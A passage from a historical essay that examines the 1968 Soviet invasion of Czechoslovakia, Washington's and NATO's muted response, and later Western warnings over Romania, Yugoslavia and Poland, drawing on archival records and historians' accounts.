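On 5 January 1968 the Czechoslovak Communist Party replaced its leader, Antonín Novotný, with Alexander Dubček, a Slovak official little known abroad. Dubček's party relaxed censorship and promised civil liberties under communist rule, and the next eight months became known as the Prague Spring. Nobody took up arms, and the government never asked to leave the Warsaw Pact, but the Soviet Union invaded anyway. Although American officials had at least considered several ways of helping Hungary in 1956, nobody at the recorded meetings in Washington in 1968 proposed any military help for Czechoslovakia.

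### A loyal ally's reforms

The reforms grew out of economic trouble. In 1964 experts under the economist Ota Šik began drafting plans to give producers wide independence on market principles, according to an account published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. A second commission, under the legal scholar Zdeněk Mlynář, worked on the political system. The party adopted its Action Program in April 1968. NATO's *Political Implications of the Czechoslovakia Crisis* (1968), a draft report that the alliance's council agreed that October, lists the program's aims as a stronger parliament, equal rights for Czechs and Slovaks, freedom of speech and the press, and the rehabilitation of people wronged in the 1950s. In June parliament abolished advance censorship.

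The reformers were communists trying to make their party popular. Mlynář, who became a party secretary that year, described himself as "a reform Communist and not at all a non-Communist democrat". The political scientist H. Gordon Skilling notes in *The Prague Spring Reassessed* that Mlynář argued unsuccessfully for keeping some press censorship and limiting the formation of new parties.

In foreign policy, Dubček stayed close to Moscow. At a Warsaw Pact meeting in Sofia in March, he backed the Soviet Union against Romania, which was obstructing Soviet plans for the alliance, and said that Soviet nuclear power already guaranteed his country's security. Czechoslovakia was also a major arms supplier to North Vietnam, which was at war with the United States. *Selection and Editorial Policies*, the preface to the State Department's volume of documents on the crisis, calls the reformers "fundamentally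 hostile to the United States" and the Johnson administration "an interested observer".

The historian Vojtech Mastny (2005), in *Was 1968 a Strategic Watershed of the Cold War?*, used archives from both alliances to work out what alarmed the Soviet leaders. When the Politburo (the party's ruling committee, called the Presidium in 1956) met with military chiefs in May, they talked about the future of socialism in Czechoslovakia and hardly mentioned NATO. A free press and a party that tolerated rivals threatened the monopoly of power on which every government in the bloc rested. Czechoslovakia's neighbours were more frightened than Moscow. On 19 April the Polish leader, Gomułka, whom Khrushchev had nearly removed by force in 1956, told the Warsaw Pact's Soviet commander, Marshal Yakubovsky, that they should consider occupying Czechoslovakia. Mastny found no earlier record of such a suggestion.

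Mastny finds no evidence for some writers' suggestion that Moscow invaded mainly to station nuclear warheads in Czechoslovakia, since Prague had already agreed to accept them. NATO's diplomats, working without Soviet papers, also concluded that the main motive was defensive. They thought Moscow feared that the bloc would erode and that the erosion would reach the Soviet Union itself, especially Ukraine.

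In Hungary, the collapse of party rule and the withdrawal from the Warsaw Pact came within days of each other, so it is hard to say how much each mattered to Moscow. In Czechoslovakia only party rule was in doubt, so an American promise not to recruit the country as an ally, like the one Dulles offered in 1956, would have addressed a concern that hardly anyone in Moscow had.

### From warnings to a decision

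The Soviet Union began preparing to intervene well before it decided to do so. On 4 April the Politburo authorised Marshal Grechko, the defence minister, to prepare an intervention, and on 8 April he issued the first secret orders. In May Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, got Dubček's consent to Warsaw Pact manoeuvres on Czechoslovak soil. The scenario for the June exercise was a surprise attack by twenty Western divisions and up to 483 nuclear explosions, with eight Czechoslovak divisions holding the line until help came. Mastny thinks the organisers wanted to show that the Czechoslovak army could not do its job, and to frighten Dubček into changing course. The exercise also gave the armies practice in moving into the country.

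On 2 and 3 July the Soviet leaders discussed sending troops but could not decide. In mid-July they met the leaders of Poland, East Germany, Hungary and Bulgaria in Warsaw. The five parties wrote to Prague, calling the situation "unacceptable" and demanding that the Czechoslovak party retake control of the press and shut down political organisations opposed to socialism. Dubček's leadership rejected the criticism.

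When the Politburo met again on 19 July, Brezhnev still wanted a political solution because he feared an invasion might set off a military conflict with the West. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, reassured him that "there is no danger of a large-scale war now", and added that if they let Czechoslovakia go, others might be tempted. A week later the Politburo provisionally set the invasion for mid-August but kept negotiating.

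The Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders met at the border station of Čierna nad Tisou from 29 July to 1 August, and each side left believing that the other would do as it hoped. On 3 August the leaders of the other four parties behind the Warsaw letter joined them in Bratislava to sign a declaration of unity. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Czechoslovakia to the Department of State* (1968), American diplomats in Prague credited Dubček with "staring down the Soviet threat of force". They also warned that a clause in the Bratislava declaration, which made defending socialism an international obligation of all the signatories, could later justify an intervention.

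Dubček did little that satisfied Moscow, and on 6 August the Soviet leaders decided to invade unless he reversed course. A week later Brezhnev telephoned him and complained for more than an hour. In the transcript, from the National Security Archive's *The Prague Spring '68*, Dubček says he would be content to return to his old job, and that if the Politburo thinks he is deceiving it, "you should take the measures you regard as appropriate". Brezhnev replies that such measures would be easier if Dubček and his comrades said more openly that they expected them. On 18 August the five leaders gave the final approval in Moscow. A Czechoslovak party congress due on 9 September would probably have removed Moscow's remaining allies from the leadership, which helps explain why the five did not wait.

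### The invasion and the order not to fight

The troops crossed the border shortly before midnight on 20 August. Mastny puts the force at half a million men, but three days later General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President Johnson it was 190,000 to 250,000 men in 19 to 24 divisions. Nearly all the troops were Soviet, with small contingents from Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria. Western governments believed that East Germany had invaded too, but a last-minute change of plan kept its combat units at home because Czechs would have compared them with the Nazis.

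General Martin Dzúr, the defence minister, ordered the Czechoslovak army not to resist, and it obeyed. This kept deaths far below Hungary's. The invasion and occupation killed more than a hundred Czechs and Slovaks by the end of 1968, many of them in collisions with military vehicles, while about 2,500 Hungarians died in 1956.

The order was partly a military judgment. Most of the army was stationed in the west of the country, facing West Germany, where the Soviets planned to surround it within hours. Much of the officer corps was also conservative and pro-Soviet. Dzúr had said in July that Moscow was right to object to anti-Soviet attacks in the Czechoslovak press, and he kept his post for years after the invasion.

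The political leaders had never prepared to fight and saw no point in starting. President Ludvík Svoboda, a general who had fought beside the Red Army in the war, was the bluntest. According to *Nightfrost in Prague* (Mlynář, 1980), he shouted at Dubček's colleagues in the Kremlin a few days later, "I will not permit thousands to die just because of your jabbering." In a typescript that circulated in Prague a decade later, which Skilling reviews alongside Mlynář's book, an anonymous former communist thought the leaders had no excuse for failing to foresee the invasion and prepare a defence. He compared their surrender with the decision not to fight Hitler in 1938.

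Armed resistance by the Czechoslovaks would probably not have brought in the West, which had not intervened when Hungarians fought twelve years earlier. Visible preparations to resist, made in the spring, might have done more to deter the invasion, because Brezhnev was still hesitating in July and the size of the invading force suggests that his generals took the possibility of resistance seriously. But such preparations might equally have convinced Brezhnev that Prague was leaving the Soviet bloc.

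Czechoslovak civilians hindered the occupation more than their army did. They took down road signs and refused to give directions, while Soviet food trains ran late and helicopters landed in the wrong places. The political plan failed. At the Soviet embassy, the ambassador proposed a "workers' and peasants' government" to a group of Czechoslovak hardliners, but they could not agree on who should lead it, and Svoboda rejected it. Soviet leaders therefore had to negotiate with Dubček, whom their troops had arrested and flown to the Soviet Union.

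By the time Mlynář reached the Kremlin on 25 August, the Soviet side had given up on installing a new leadership. In exchange, the Czechoslovaks had agreed to annul a party congress that had met secretly in Prague after the invasion and to withdraw their country's case from the UN Security Council. The next evening every member of the delegation except František Kriegel signed the Moscow Protocol, which accepted the occupation. Mlynář compared the delegates to people "blackmailed by gangsters" who tell themselves they are negotiating.

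In late September Moscow published its justification, which became known as the Brezhnev Doctrine. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Crisis in Czechoslovakia Texts* dates it to the 25th. The doctrine holds that socialism in any one country concerns all socialist countries, so the others have a right and a duty to defend it when it is in danger, by force if necessary. In practice Moscow would decide when it was in danger. Mastny regards the doctrine as putting into words what the Soviet Union had long practised, and the clause that the American embassy noticed in the Bratislava declaration supports this view. The doctrine also let Moscow publicly claim a sphere of influence while calling it a duty that socialist states owed each other.

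### Washington on the night of 20 August

At 7.05 p.m., Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, asked for an urgent meeting with Johnson. He arrived at the White House at 8.15, when it was past one in the morning in Prague. The State Department's *Summary of Meeting* (1968) records that Johnson first talked about a film of his 1967 meeting with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, his haircut and Eisenhower's heart attacks, and offered Dobrynin a Fresca. Dobrynin then read out a message from the Soviet government, which said that Czechoslovakia's government had asked its allies for help, including military help, against a conspiracy of external and internal forces, and that Soviet units had orders to enter the country. The Soviet government said the units would leave once the threat had passed, and that these steps "in no degree" touched American state interests and should not harm Soviet-American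 relations.

Johnson thanked Dobrynin and said he would study the message with Rusk, his Secretary of State, in the morning. He then returned to the wording of an announcement, due from both governments at ten the next day, that he would visit the Soviet Union in early October. The meeting ended after a discussion of Texas history. Dobrynin later wrote that the most remarkable thing about that evening was Johnson's continued hope for a summit, and Mastny remarks that it was not the president's finest hour. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, had summarised the message accurately in front of Johnson, but the president did not seem to grasp how serious it was until his advisers gathered.

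The National Security Council met at 10.15. According to the State Department's *Notes of Emergency Meeting of the National Security Council*, Rusk began by saying, "This surprises me." Johnson called the invasion aggression and asked whether they could still talk to the Soviets, and whether going to a summit would look like condoning it. Rusk thought the timing showed contempt for the United States, since Moscow had just sent friendly messages about missile talks and the summit. But he thought little could be done if the Czechs themselves stayed silent, and he worried that Moscow would respond to American support for them by putting pressure on West Berlin.

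Wheeler told them, "There is no military action we can take," and explained that the United States did not have the forces. He called Dobrynin's message an insult that amounted to telling Washington to keep its hands off. George Ball, the ambassador to the United Nations, said they could not be idle at the UN. Vice President Hubert Humphrey, who was about to become the Democratic candidate for president, is the last speaker in the notes. He urged caution because the Czechs had "touched the heart of the Communist revolution", and concluded, "All you can do is snort and talk."

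At 11.22 Johnson telephoned Richard Nixon, the Republican candidate, and told him they had "something [on] the order of Hungary" on their hands, according to the Miller Center's *Something [on] the Order of Hungary* (1968). A Nixon adviser, in a recollection published by the Hoover Institution, thought Johnson wanted to keep Nixon from attacking the administration's "feeble response".

Rusk saw Dobrynin at about 11.30. He said his government did not understand the reference to a Czechoslovak request, since Prague radio was reporting that the president, the prime minister and the party leader had known nothing of the invasion. His government also did not know of any outside aggression against Czechoslovakia. He told Dobrynin that the summit announcement was off. According to Rusk's later account, he also answered the claim that American interests were unaffected, pointing to Berlin, which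 the United States was committed to defend. He made no threat on behalf of Czechoslovakia.

On 22 August Johnson told his cabinet that the United States had no commitment to intervene militarily and that doing so would serve neither Czech nor American interests. Rusk said intervention would mean a world war. The next day he added that the government had not considered military action and that Czechoslovakia had not asked for it. He thought the best weapon left was a unanimous and highly charged reaction from the rest of the world. The Security Council had voted thirteen to two to put the invasion on its agenda, with only the Soviet Union and Hungary against. The Soviet Union then vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion, and within days the Moscow agreement obliged Prague to drop the case.

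The war in Vietnam is the usual explanation for such a mild response. Vít Fojtek (2008), in *U.S. Foreign Policy Towards Czechoslovakia in 1968*, shows how much Johnson counted on Moscow. In June Kosygin had written to him that a full halt to American bombing could bring a breakthrough with North Vietnam, and Johnson's advisers hoped that Soviet pressure on Hanoi would end the war. Fojtek concludes that this practically ruled out anything but a rhetorical reaction. He claims too much about the use of force, because the United States had not fought for Hungary either, when it had no war in Asia. But Vietnam helps explain why Washington imposed so few political penalties.

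The penalties Washington imposed were brief or small. It cancelled the summit announcement, a second inaugural flight by a Soviet airliner and a tour by a Minnesota band. On 13 September Dobrynin brought Rostow a message about Vietnam and a meeting between the two leaders, and asked whether Washington would first demand a commitment to withdraw from Czechoslovakia. Rostow said it was setting no conditions. Three days later Paul Nitze, the deputy secretary of defense, told colleagues that Johnson would wreck the Atlantic alliance if he "gets into bed with Kosygin". Clark Clifford, the secretary of defense, replied that he was for anything that would get the president to stop the bombing.

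### What Moscow heard before the invasion

American officials had decided early to keep quiet. On 10 August, at Johnson's ranch, Rusk explained the policy to Nixon: "Don't give the Russians a pretext for action." Jacob Beam, the ambassador in Prague, later gave two reasons for it: the Czechs discouraged Western involvement, and silence was least likely to provoke an attack. In late July, according to RFE/RL, the embassy in Moscow had warned that Soviet military action was highly probable. But the Bratislava declaration reassured most diplomats, and they had no plan when the attack came.

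Rusk had spoken to Dobrynin about Czechoslovakia on 22 July, after Soviet newspapers accused the CIA and the Pentagon of plotting there. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he denies the charges and says the United States "had not sought to involve itself in this situation". He cites Jefferson on the right of peoples to order their own affairs. He also asks whether the accusations were a preparation for action against Czechoslovakia, which he says could only have "a very negative effect on our relations". The Soviet transcript, which Mastny quotes, adds a line in which Rusk says the question is one for the Czechs first and, apart from that, "a matter for the Czechs and the other nations of the Warsaw Pact".

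Either side could have altered its record. An American note-taker had reason to leave the sentence out, and a Soviet diplomat had reason to turn a vaguer remark into what his superiors wanted to hear. Even in the American version, Rusk warned only of damaged relations. On 19 August, a day before the invasion, Eugene Rostow, a senior State Department official and Walt's brother, told Dobrynin at a dinner on the presidential yacht that Washington had tried not to make the problem more complex for Moscow. Dobrynin said his government appreciated it.

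Mastny thinks the crucial flaw in this policy was the belief that the Soviet decision depended on Western behaviour. He is right that events in Prague drove the decision and that American silence did not prevent the invasion. But his own evidence on the Politburo's meeting of 19 July suggests that Western behaviour mattered more than he allows. Brezhnev held back partly because he feared a clash with the West, and Gromyko removed that fear. Rusk spoke to Dobrynin three days later, and before the end of the month the Politburo had a provisional date for the invasion. The Soviet leaders would have found the decision harder if they had expected the West to fight.

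### Did Johnson confirm the division of Europe?

Skilling reports a more damaging account from the German edition of Mlynář's memoirs (1978). During the Moscow talks, Brezhnev told the Czechoslovak delegation that Soviet soldiers had reached the Elbe in the war and that it had been the Soviet boundary ever since. He said Moscow would defend it even at the risk of a new war. But he saw no such risk, because President Johnson had assured him that the American government still recognised the results of Yalta and of Potsdam, the conference where the victors had settled the occupation of Germany. If this is true, the United States had made its tacit concession explicit.

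Mlynář is a good witness to what Brezhnev said because he was in the Kremlin and his memoir is hard on himself and his colleagues. Johnson and the Soviet leaders were also in contact at the time. The CPSU Politburo's *Decisions of the Politburo of the Central Committee of the CPSU* (1968) records that on 18 August, the day of the final approval for the invasion, the Soviet leaders approved Kosygin's answer to a letter Johnson had sent on 30 July.

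The date of that decision makes it look like stronger evidence than it is. The decision concerns a Soviet answer to Johnson, whereas the story is about an American answer to Brezhnev, and it doesn't record what the Soviet answer was about. The Soviet messages Rusk mentioned on the night of the invasion were about nuclear explosions, missile talks and the summit. The American records of the meetings with Dobrynin in July and August contain no assurance about Yalta or Potsdam.

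The French president, Charles de Gaulle, was at the time blaming the invasion on Yalta. Rusk denied the underlying charge at a National Security Council meeting in early September, saying that the United States had "never had any understanding with the Soviet Union about respective spheres of influence". The State Department's *Summary Notes of the 590th Meeting of the National Security Council* also record him blaming the crisis on Soviet violations of the Yalta agreement, which had called for free elections. His denial is better evidence than a press statement because the meeting was secret, although he was also telling colleagues what "everyone" ought to know.

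His answer also shows that Mlynář's story is ambiguous. An American president could sincerely affirm Yalta and mean free elections, while Brezhnev would take him to mean a Europe divided at the Elbe. Brezhnev also had a motive to exaggerate, since he wanted frightened men to sign a surrender and they were more likely to sign if they believed nobody would help them. He may have been embellishing what Rusk had told Dobrynin in July. On 20 August Johnson had told Dobrynin that he shared Rusk's position and that "you can rely on it".

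Brezhnev probably said something close to what Mlynář remembered. Johnson probably never gave him the assurance in that form, but Moscow did not need it. The Indian journalist Girilal Jain argued in *Russo-American Relations. Czechoslovakia No More Than a Distraction* that respect for the status quo in divided Europe was implicit in relations between the two powers. Rostow's answer about the summit in September is firmer evidence for that view than Mlynář's memoir, because both the question and the reply are on record.

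### What NATO did with its forces

NATO was reducing its forces when the crisis began. In the spring the United States had announced it would withdraw 35,000 troops and 96 of its 216 tactical aircraft from Germany. In June the alliance's ministers met in Reykjavik and offered to negotiate mutual force cuts. American and West German units also moved back from the Czechoslovak border that summer, which gave Moscow one less pretext to invade.

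NATO's officers could see the Soviet build-up. On 25 July the chairman of its Military Committee judged that Soviet forces were well placed to intervene and that the alliance would probably get no warning. Political analysts still expected Moscow not to invade. When the invasion came, three of NATO's top officials were on holiday, one of them on a boat without a radio, and staff at its headquarters learned of it from the wire services. Some national commanders put troops on alert on their own initiative, but the alliance itself called for vigilance rather than a general alert.

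Soviet commanders also tried to avoid a clash. They kept their troops well back from the West German frontier and left the airfields near it alone. Viktor Suvorov, who took part as an officer and later defected, recalled orders to halt and hold fire on meeting NATO forces while seizing as much territory as possible, so that diplomats could divide the country afterwards. Mastny infers that, if the account is true, Moscow would have accepted a partition of Czechoslovakia rather than risk war with an advancing NATO army. He adds that the documents that could confirm or refute it are locked in Russian military archives. One officer's recollection is weak evidence for this conclusion, and some American evidence points the other way. Johnson told the National Security Council in September that the Soviets had taken measures to make sure nobody blocked them, apparently referring to a missile alert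 on the day of the invasion. Both accounts could be true, since Moscow could have ordered its troops to avoid an accidental battle while preparing to threaten something much worse.

Within weeks NATO cancelled its current and planned force reductions in Europe. Clifford had told the cabinet on 22 August that the invasion might help them resist a troop cutback. Some senators had wanted to reduce the American force in Europe to 50,000. In November the allies condemned the invasion and restated their aims of defence and détente, the easing of tension with the Soviet bloc. They also issued a mild warning against further interventions, when Washington feared for Romania and Yugoslavia.

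### The price Moscow paid

The invasion first set back arms control. Johnson never held his summit, and the two powers did not open talks on limiting strategic weapons until late 1969, when Nixon was president. The delay hurt both sides, and Washington had been nearly as keen as Moscow to end it. NATO's October report recommended fewer contacts with leaders of the invading states but wanted work on arms control to continue. According to the report, Soviet leaders saw détente mainly as a way of living with the United States on the basis of a mutual second-strike capability. The invasion did not change that capability, which is one reason the talks recovered.

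Moscow lost more among communists. It had been organising a world conference of communist parties, largely to isolate China, and on 21 August the American embassy in Moscow thought the planned November date faced "virtually insuperable odds". The conference did not meet until June 1969. According to NATO's report, parties that depended on Soviet money would obey Moscow again, but any association with Moscow was now a burden for parties with voters of their own, above all in Western Europe.

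The invasion also weakened the Warsaw Pact militarily. The Czechoslovak army had been a crucial part of the Pact's front against West Germany. It came out of the invasion demoralised and purged of some of its best officers, and Mastny argues that it never recovered. Soviet planners had to station their own troops in a country that the Czechoslovak army had previously defended for them.

These losses are part of Mastny's case that 1968 was a strategic turning point. He argues against the quip, attributed to Johnson, among others, that the invasion was "an accident on the road to détente". Before 1968, he writes, both alliances were close to paralysis, NATO because of French resistance to American leadership and the Warsaw Pact because of Romania. NATO came out of the crisis with its forces intact and a reason to improve them. The Soviet army had trouble supplying itself with food and fuel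 even though its opponent did not shoot, which made its plan to reach the Rhine in a week look doubtful. Each side had seen the other act more cautiously than its war plans assumed, and after 1968 neither deliberately risked disaster in Europe. The Soviet Union announced a doctrine of intervention but never again applied it in Eastern Europe.

Mastny makes a good case about the armies, but he is less convincing when he argues that 1968 created the caution he describes, since both powers had behaved in much the same way over Hungary. NATO's planners did not draw his conclusions either, and in December 1968 they still believed they could not stop a Soviet attack without nuclear weapons.

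NATO's own assessment, written six weeks after the invasion, was less hopeful. It listed how the invasion had hurt the Soviet Union, but called it a "hard fact" that Moscow had tightened its grip on Eastern Europe. In April 1969 Gustáv Husák, who had helped the Soviet side in the Kremlin talks, replaced Dubček as party leader and began undoing the reforms. The last Soviet troops left Czechoslovakia in 1991.

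## Romania and Yugoslavia in 1968, Poland in 1980–81: where the West gave warnings

Before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, Rusk had warned Moscow only that its relations with Washington would suffer. Ten days after the invasion, President Johnson publicly warned against another in Eastern Europe, and in December 1980 President Carter and his allies gave similar warnings over Poland. The Soviet army did not invade Romania, Yugoslavia or Poland. The warnings helped prevent these invasions only if Moscow had seriously considered invading and the warnings influenced its decision not to.

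### The scare over Romania

Romania belonged to the Warsaw Pact, but the last Soviet troops had left it in 1958. Its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, kept the party in complete control at home but pursued an independent foreign policy. In 1967 he established relations with West Germany and, after the Arab-Israeli war, kept relations with Israel when the rest of the bloc broke them off. Romania took no part in the invasion of Czechoslovakia. On 21 August 1968 Ceaușescu condemned it before a crowd in Bucharest and announced that he would arm the population. *Czechoslovak Crisis or the Most Tense Moment* (Pascaru, 2025) reports that the next day his defence minister told troops to open fire without waiting for orders if invaders passed a certain line.

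Within days of the invasion of Czechoslovakia, American officials began planning for a possible Soviet invasion of Romania. On 24 August, *Information Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs* (Leddy, 1968) listed six possible responses, none of which would have defended Romania. The United States could visibly raise NATO's alert level, send back the forces it was withdrawing from Europe, reinforce the Berlin garrison, add Marines in the Mediterranean, prepare military aid for Yugoslavia and cut contacts with the invaders.

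The alarm peaked on Friday 30 August. That evening Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, asked to see Rusk the next morning without saying why. Ten days earlier he had asked for a meeting to announce the invasion of Czechoslovakia, so Rusk had him come at once. His message this time was also about Czechoslovakia. Rusk then raised the "alarming rumors" about Romania and stressed, in a telegram that the CIA (1968) has released, that they had not come from the Romanians. He said an invasion would have "incalculable consequences", according to the State Department's notes of the National Security Council meeting a few days later. Dobrynin had no instructions but personally doubted that anything would happen.

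Johnson spoke the same day to a convention of milk producers in San Antonio. He mentioned the rumours, without naming Romania, and said no one should "unleash the dogs of war".

On Saturday Johnson's national security adviser, Rostow, sent him a draft letter to Kosygin, the Soviet premier. In *Telegram From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson, in Texas*, Rostow explained that if anything happened in Romania, it might happen in the week beginning 2 September. In the draft, Johnson hoped that Moscow would "hold its hand" if it was planning to move against Romania or any other country in Eastern Europe. He gave much the same assurance that Dulles had given in 1956, that the United States had no wish to threaten Soviet security there. He pointed out that events in Eastern Europe had twice set off a world war in their lifetimes, in 1914 "without anyone really intending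 it", but he did not threaten to do anything.

That wording was shrewd, because a government that does not intend to fight can still truthfully say that a war might start by accident. But Johnson apparently never sent the letter. The State Department volume's editors found no evidence that he did, and by Saturday evening he had less need to, because Dobrynin had called on Rusk at home to say that Moscow had told him the reports were unfounded.

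Rusk told the National Security Council that this answer had come promptly after the president's speech. Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that 19 Soviet divisions could move into Romania with two or three days' notice and would quickly overwhelm it. Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador in Moscow, thought an invasion unlikely because nothing threatened communist rule in Romania. Johnson was already complaining that critics accused him of overreacting if he spoke out and nothing happened, and of failing to act if he kept quiet and something did.

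### A bloc member, an outsider and the neutrals

By October the State Department had worked out how much each threatened country mattered to the United States. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Interdepartmental Regional Group for European Affairs*, Leddy sent his superiors separate papers on Romania, Yugoslavia, Austria and Berlin. The United States had troops in Berlin and was committed to fight there.

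The paper on Romania ruled out military action because it could start a third world war in an area where the United States had no commitment and "in which the Soviet Union considers its interests paramount". It said NATO was unlikely to get enough troops there in time, and the public was unlikely to risk war for a communist government that had used Stalinist methods when it had not done so for the more attractive reformers in Prague. It added that a Soviet invasion might even weaken the Warsaw Pact, since Moscow would need extra troops to hold down the Romanian army.

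This argument rests mainly on the fear of war, but the drafters also counted Moscow's view of its interests as a reason to stay out, as Davis and Quarles had over Hungary. This fits badly with what Rusk had told the Yugoslav ambassador on 29 August. In the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States 1964-1968 Volume XVII Eastern Europe*, he says there was no understanding with Moscow over Czechoslovakia, "tacit or otherwise", and objects that a sphere of influence implies a "master race" within it. Both he and the drafters were probably sincere. The United States rejected the Soviet claim to a sphere of influence in principle but still took it into account when planning.

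If the Soviets did invade Romania, the drafters wanted Rusk to warn Dobrynin that a move against Germany, Berlin, Austria or Yugoslavia could start a world war. The warning would not have covered Romania itself.

Yugoslavia was communist but had broken with Stalin in 1948 and never joined the Warsaw Pact. The United States had given it economic and military aid, and in 1954 Yugoslavia had signed a defence treaty, the Balkan Pact, with Greece and Turkey, both NATO members. A Soviet army in Yugoslavia would have threatened Greece and Italy directly and put Soviet forces on the Adriatic. The drafters therefore proposed going much further than for Romania, by deploying troops, sending American military families home and referring early to "the risk and real possibility of nuclear war".

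But the drafters did not propose to fight for Yugoslavia. If the Yugoslavs asked, the United States would give them small arms, transport equipment and spare parts, and its personnel would only help deliver them. The drafters expected the Soviets to occupy large areas quickly but to have great trouble holding the country against guerrillas. They were therefore ready to talk about nuclear war over a country they planned to help only with supplies. Moscow could not have known how far the planned aid fell short of that talk, and any deterrent effect would have depended on Moscow's not knowing.

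The Yugoslavs did not ask for much more. Tito told the American under secretary of state, Nicholas Katzenbach, on 18 October that he had enough arms for 1.2 million men and needed only economic help. His deputy prime minister had asked Washington for the same earlier that month, according to *Yugoslav Fears and Pleas Following the Soviet Invasion of Czechoslovakia*. Katzenbach told reporters that nobody had asked for or offered any commitments. Mišo Pavićević, the acting foreign minister, told Katzenbach that Moscow would be deterred most by knowing that the Yugoslavs would fight, and second by evidence of Western interest. Yugoslavia had already told Moscow that its people would fight "house-to-house". In the war plans that Time's *Yugoslavia* describes, the army would delay the Soviet advance for about three days and then join 700,000 partisans in the mountains.

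Austria was a neutral democracy, and the Soviet Union had signed the 1955 treaty that restored its independence. But the October paper noted that the United States had agreed only to recognise that independence, not to protect it. Austria's chancellor had informally asked what the Americans would do if the Soviets attacked. The paper did not commit to a military response. It recommended that the American, British and French foreign ministers each tell the Soviet ambassador that a move against Austria would be a grave threat to peace. Any request for arms, air support or troops would be considered when it came.

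Finland was neutral too, but closer to Moscow. In a 1948 treaty with the Soviet Union, it had promised to resist any attack by Germany or its allies through Finnish territory. The State Department's editors list it with Austria, Yugoslavia and Romania among the countries whose independence Washington tried to bolster that autumn, but the October planners wrote no separate paper on it.

Outside NATO and Berlin, then, the United States had no firm plans to fight for anyone. The edge of the bloc was not a clear limit on the Soviet free hand. Invading some countries beyond it would have had worse consequences for Moscow, and nobody, including the Americans, was sure what the West would do.

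### The grey zone

In November NATO's ministers tried to put this into words. They had asked their planners for ways to stop another invasion. Time's *NATO* reports that one American idea was to set off a nuclear explosion inside allied territory as a warning, but no ally offered its territory for this. The ministers could not agree on what to do if Moscow invaded again.

In its communiqué of 16 November, NATO (1968) promised to defend its members against any armed attack. It also warned that a Soviet intervention affecting Europe or the Mediterranean, even indirectly, would cause an international crisis "with grave consequences". The warning named no country as protected. Rusk told the ministers that Yugoslavia and Austria were clearly related to NATO's security, but American officials then told journalists that this was not a pledge to help them, or others in the "grey areas" such as Romania.

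NATO's *Reactions from the Communist Bloc Countries* (1968) gives allied diplomats' reports of how Eastern Europe had taken this. The Yugoslavs were delighted to be in what they called the grey zone, but found it hard to work out what NATO would do for them. The Romanians thought Rusk's remarks unfortunate. In August their foreign minister had hoped that Washington would stress to Moscow the consequences of invading Romania, but by December Romanian officials feared that NATO's firmness would make Moscow press them harder. A warning that was useful to a country outside the bloc could be a liability to one inside it. Hungarian officials said that NATO was trying to extend its own sphere of influence to countries that had not asked for its protection. This served Moscow's interests, but they had a point, since a sphere of influence usually begins with a claim to have a say over a third country's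 security.

### Was there an invasion to deter?

Pascaru believes that Moscow did intend to invade Romania. He cites a Polish officer who warned Bucharest in May that Romania would follow Czechoslovakia, and a Dutch intelligence report that the invasion would come at four in the morning on 22 November. The British Foreign Office also warned of quick military action that month. The Bulgarian leader, Todor Zhivkov, had said that the allies should bring order to Czechoslovakia and Romania, and then to Yugoslavia.

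These reports show that several governments were worried and that some of Moscow's allies were keen, but not that the Soviet leaders had decided anything. Pascaru takes most of them from a single book by Larry Watts, whose views on Romania other historians dispute. The 22nd of November also passed quietly, a week after a NATO warning that committed nobody to fight.

The evidence against a planned invasion is better, though incomplete. News accounts of troop movements were unfounded as of 31 August, according to the National Security Council's *CIA Report on the situation in Czechoslovakia and Romania* (1968). Rusk had told the Yugoslav ambassador two days earlier that there was no build-up like the one around Czechoslovakia, and in October American planners still had no hard intelligence of an invasion.

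Gheorghiu's *New Information on Romanian-Soviet Relations During the Czechoslovak Crisis* (2009) publishes two letters that the Soviet leaders sent to Bucharest. In the first, on 24 August, they condemned the "unhealthy clamor" in Romania but hoped to keep relations from worsening. In the second, on 3 September, they refused to meet the Romanians because of their unfriendly acts. Gheorghiu admits that the letters reveal little about Soviet intentions. He concludes that Moscow found the Czechoslovak model of socialism far more dangerous than Romania's rebellion in foreign policy, which fits what alarmed the Politburo that spring. On Yugoslavia, Životić's *Between Fear, Doubt and Reality* (2021) finds no major military or political sign that an attack was coming.

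Johnson's warning therefore probably prevented nothing. Johnson risked little by giving it, and it may have made Moscow slightly more careful, but it is not evidence that a similar warning in July would have saved Czechoslovakia, where the Soviet leaders had a much stronger reason to act. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Intervention that Never Happened* describes records of a call between Tito and Brezhnev which suggest that the Kremlin considered intervening in Yugoslavia in 1971, even after holding back in 1968.

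### Solidarity and the alarm of December 1980

The Soviet Union certainly prepared to send troops into Poland. The Polish government raised meat prices in July 1980, and strikes spread across the country. On 31 August it signed an agreement with strikers at the Gdańsk shipyard, who were led by an electrician named Lech Wałęsa. The agreement allowed workers to form independent unions, and they founded Solidarity, which soon had nearly ten million members in a country of about 36 million. No communist government had ever had to accept an organisation of that size outside its control.

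Moscow took the Polish crisis seriously from the start. On 25 August the Politburo set up a commission on Poland under Mikhail Suslov, its chief ideologist, according to the decision translated in Kramer's *Declassified Soviet Documents on the Polish Crisis*. At the end of October the Politburo was debating whether a Polish court should register Solidarity, according to Baltic Worlds' *The Admonitory Authorities and the Foolish Subalterns*.

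In early December Colonel Ryszard Kukliński, a Polish staff officer spying for the CIA, reported a plan for 15 Soviet, two Czechoslovak and one East German division to be ready by 8 December to enter Poland under cover of an exercise. Carter had already written to Brezhnev on the 3rd, promising not to exploit events in Poland or threaten legitimate Soviet security interests there, and warning that the use of force would badly damage relations between the two countries. The promise was worded almost as Davis had wanted to word his in 1956. On the 7th Carter said publicly that preparations for an intervention seemed to be complete. NATO's ministers declared on the 12th that an intervention would change the entire international situation and that they would have to react.

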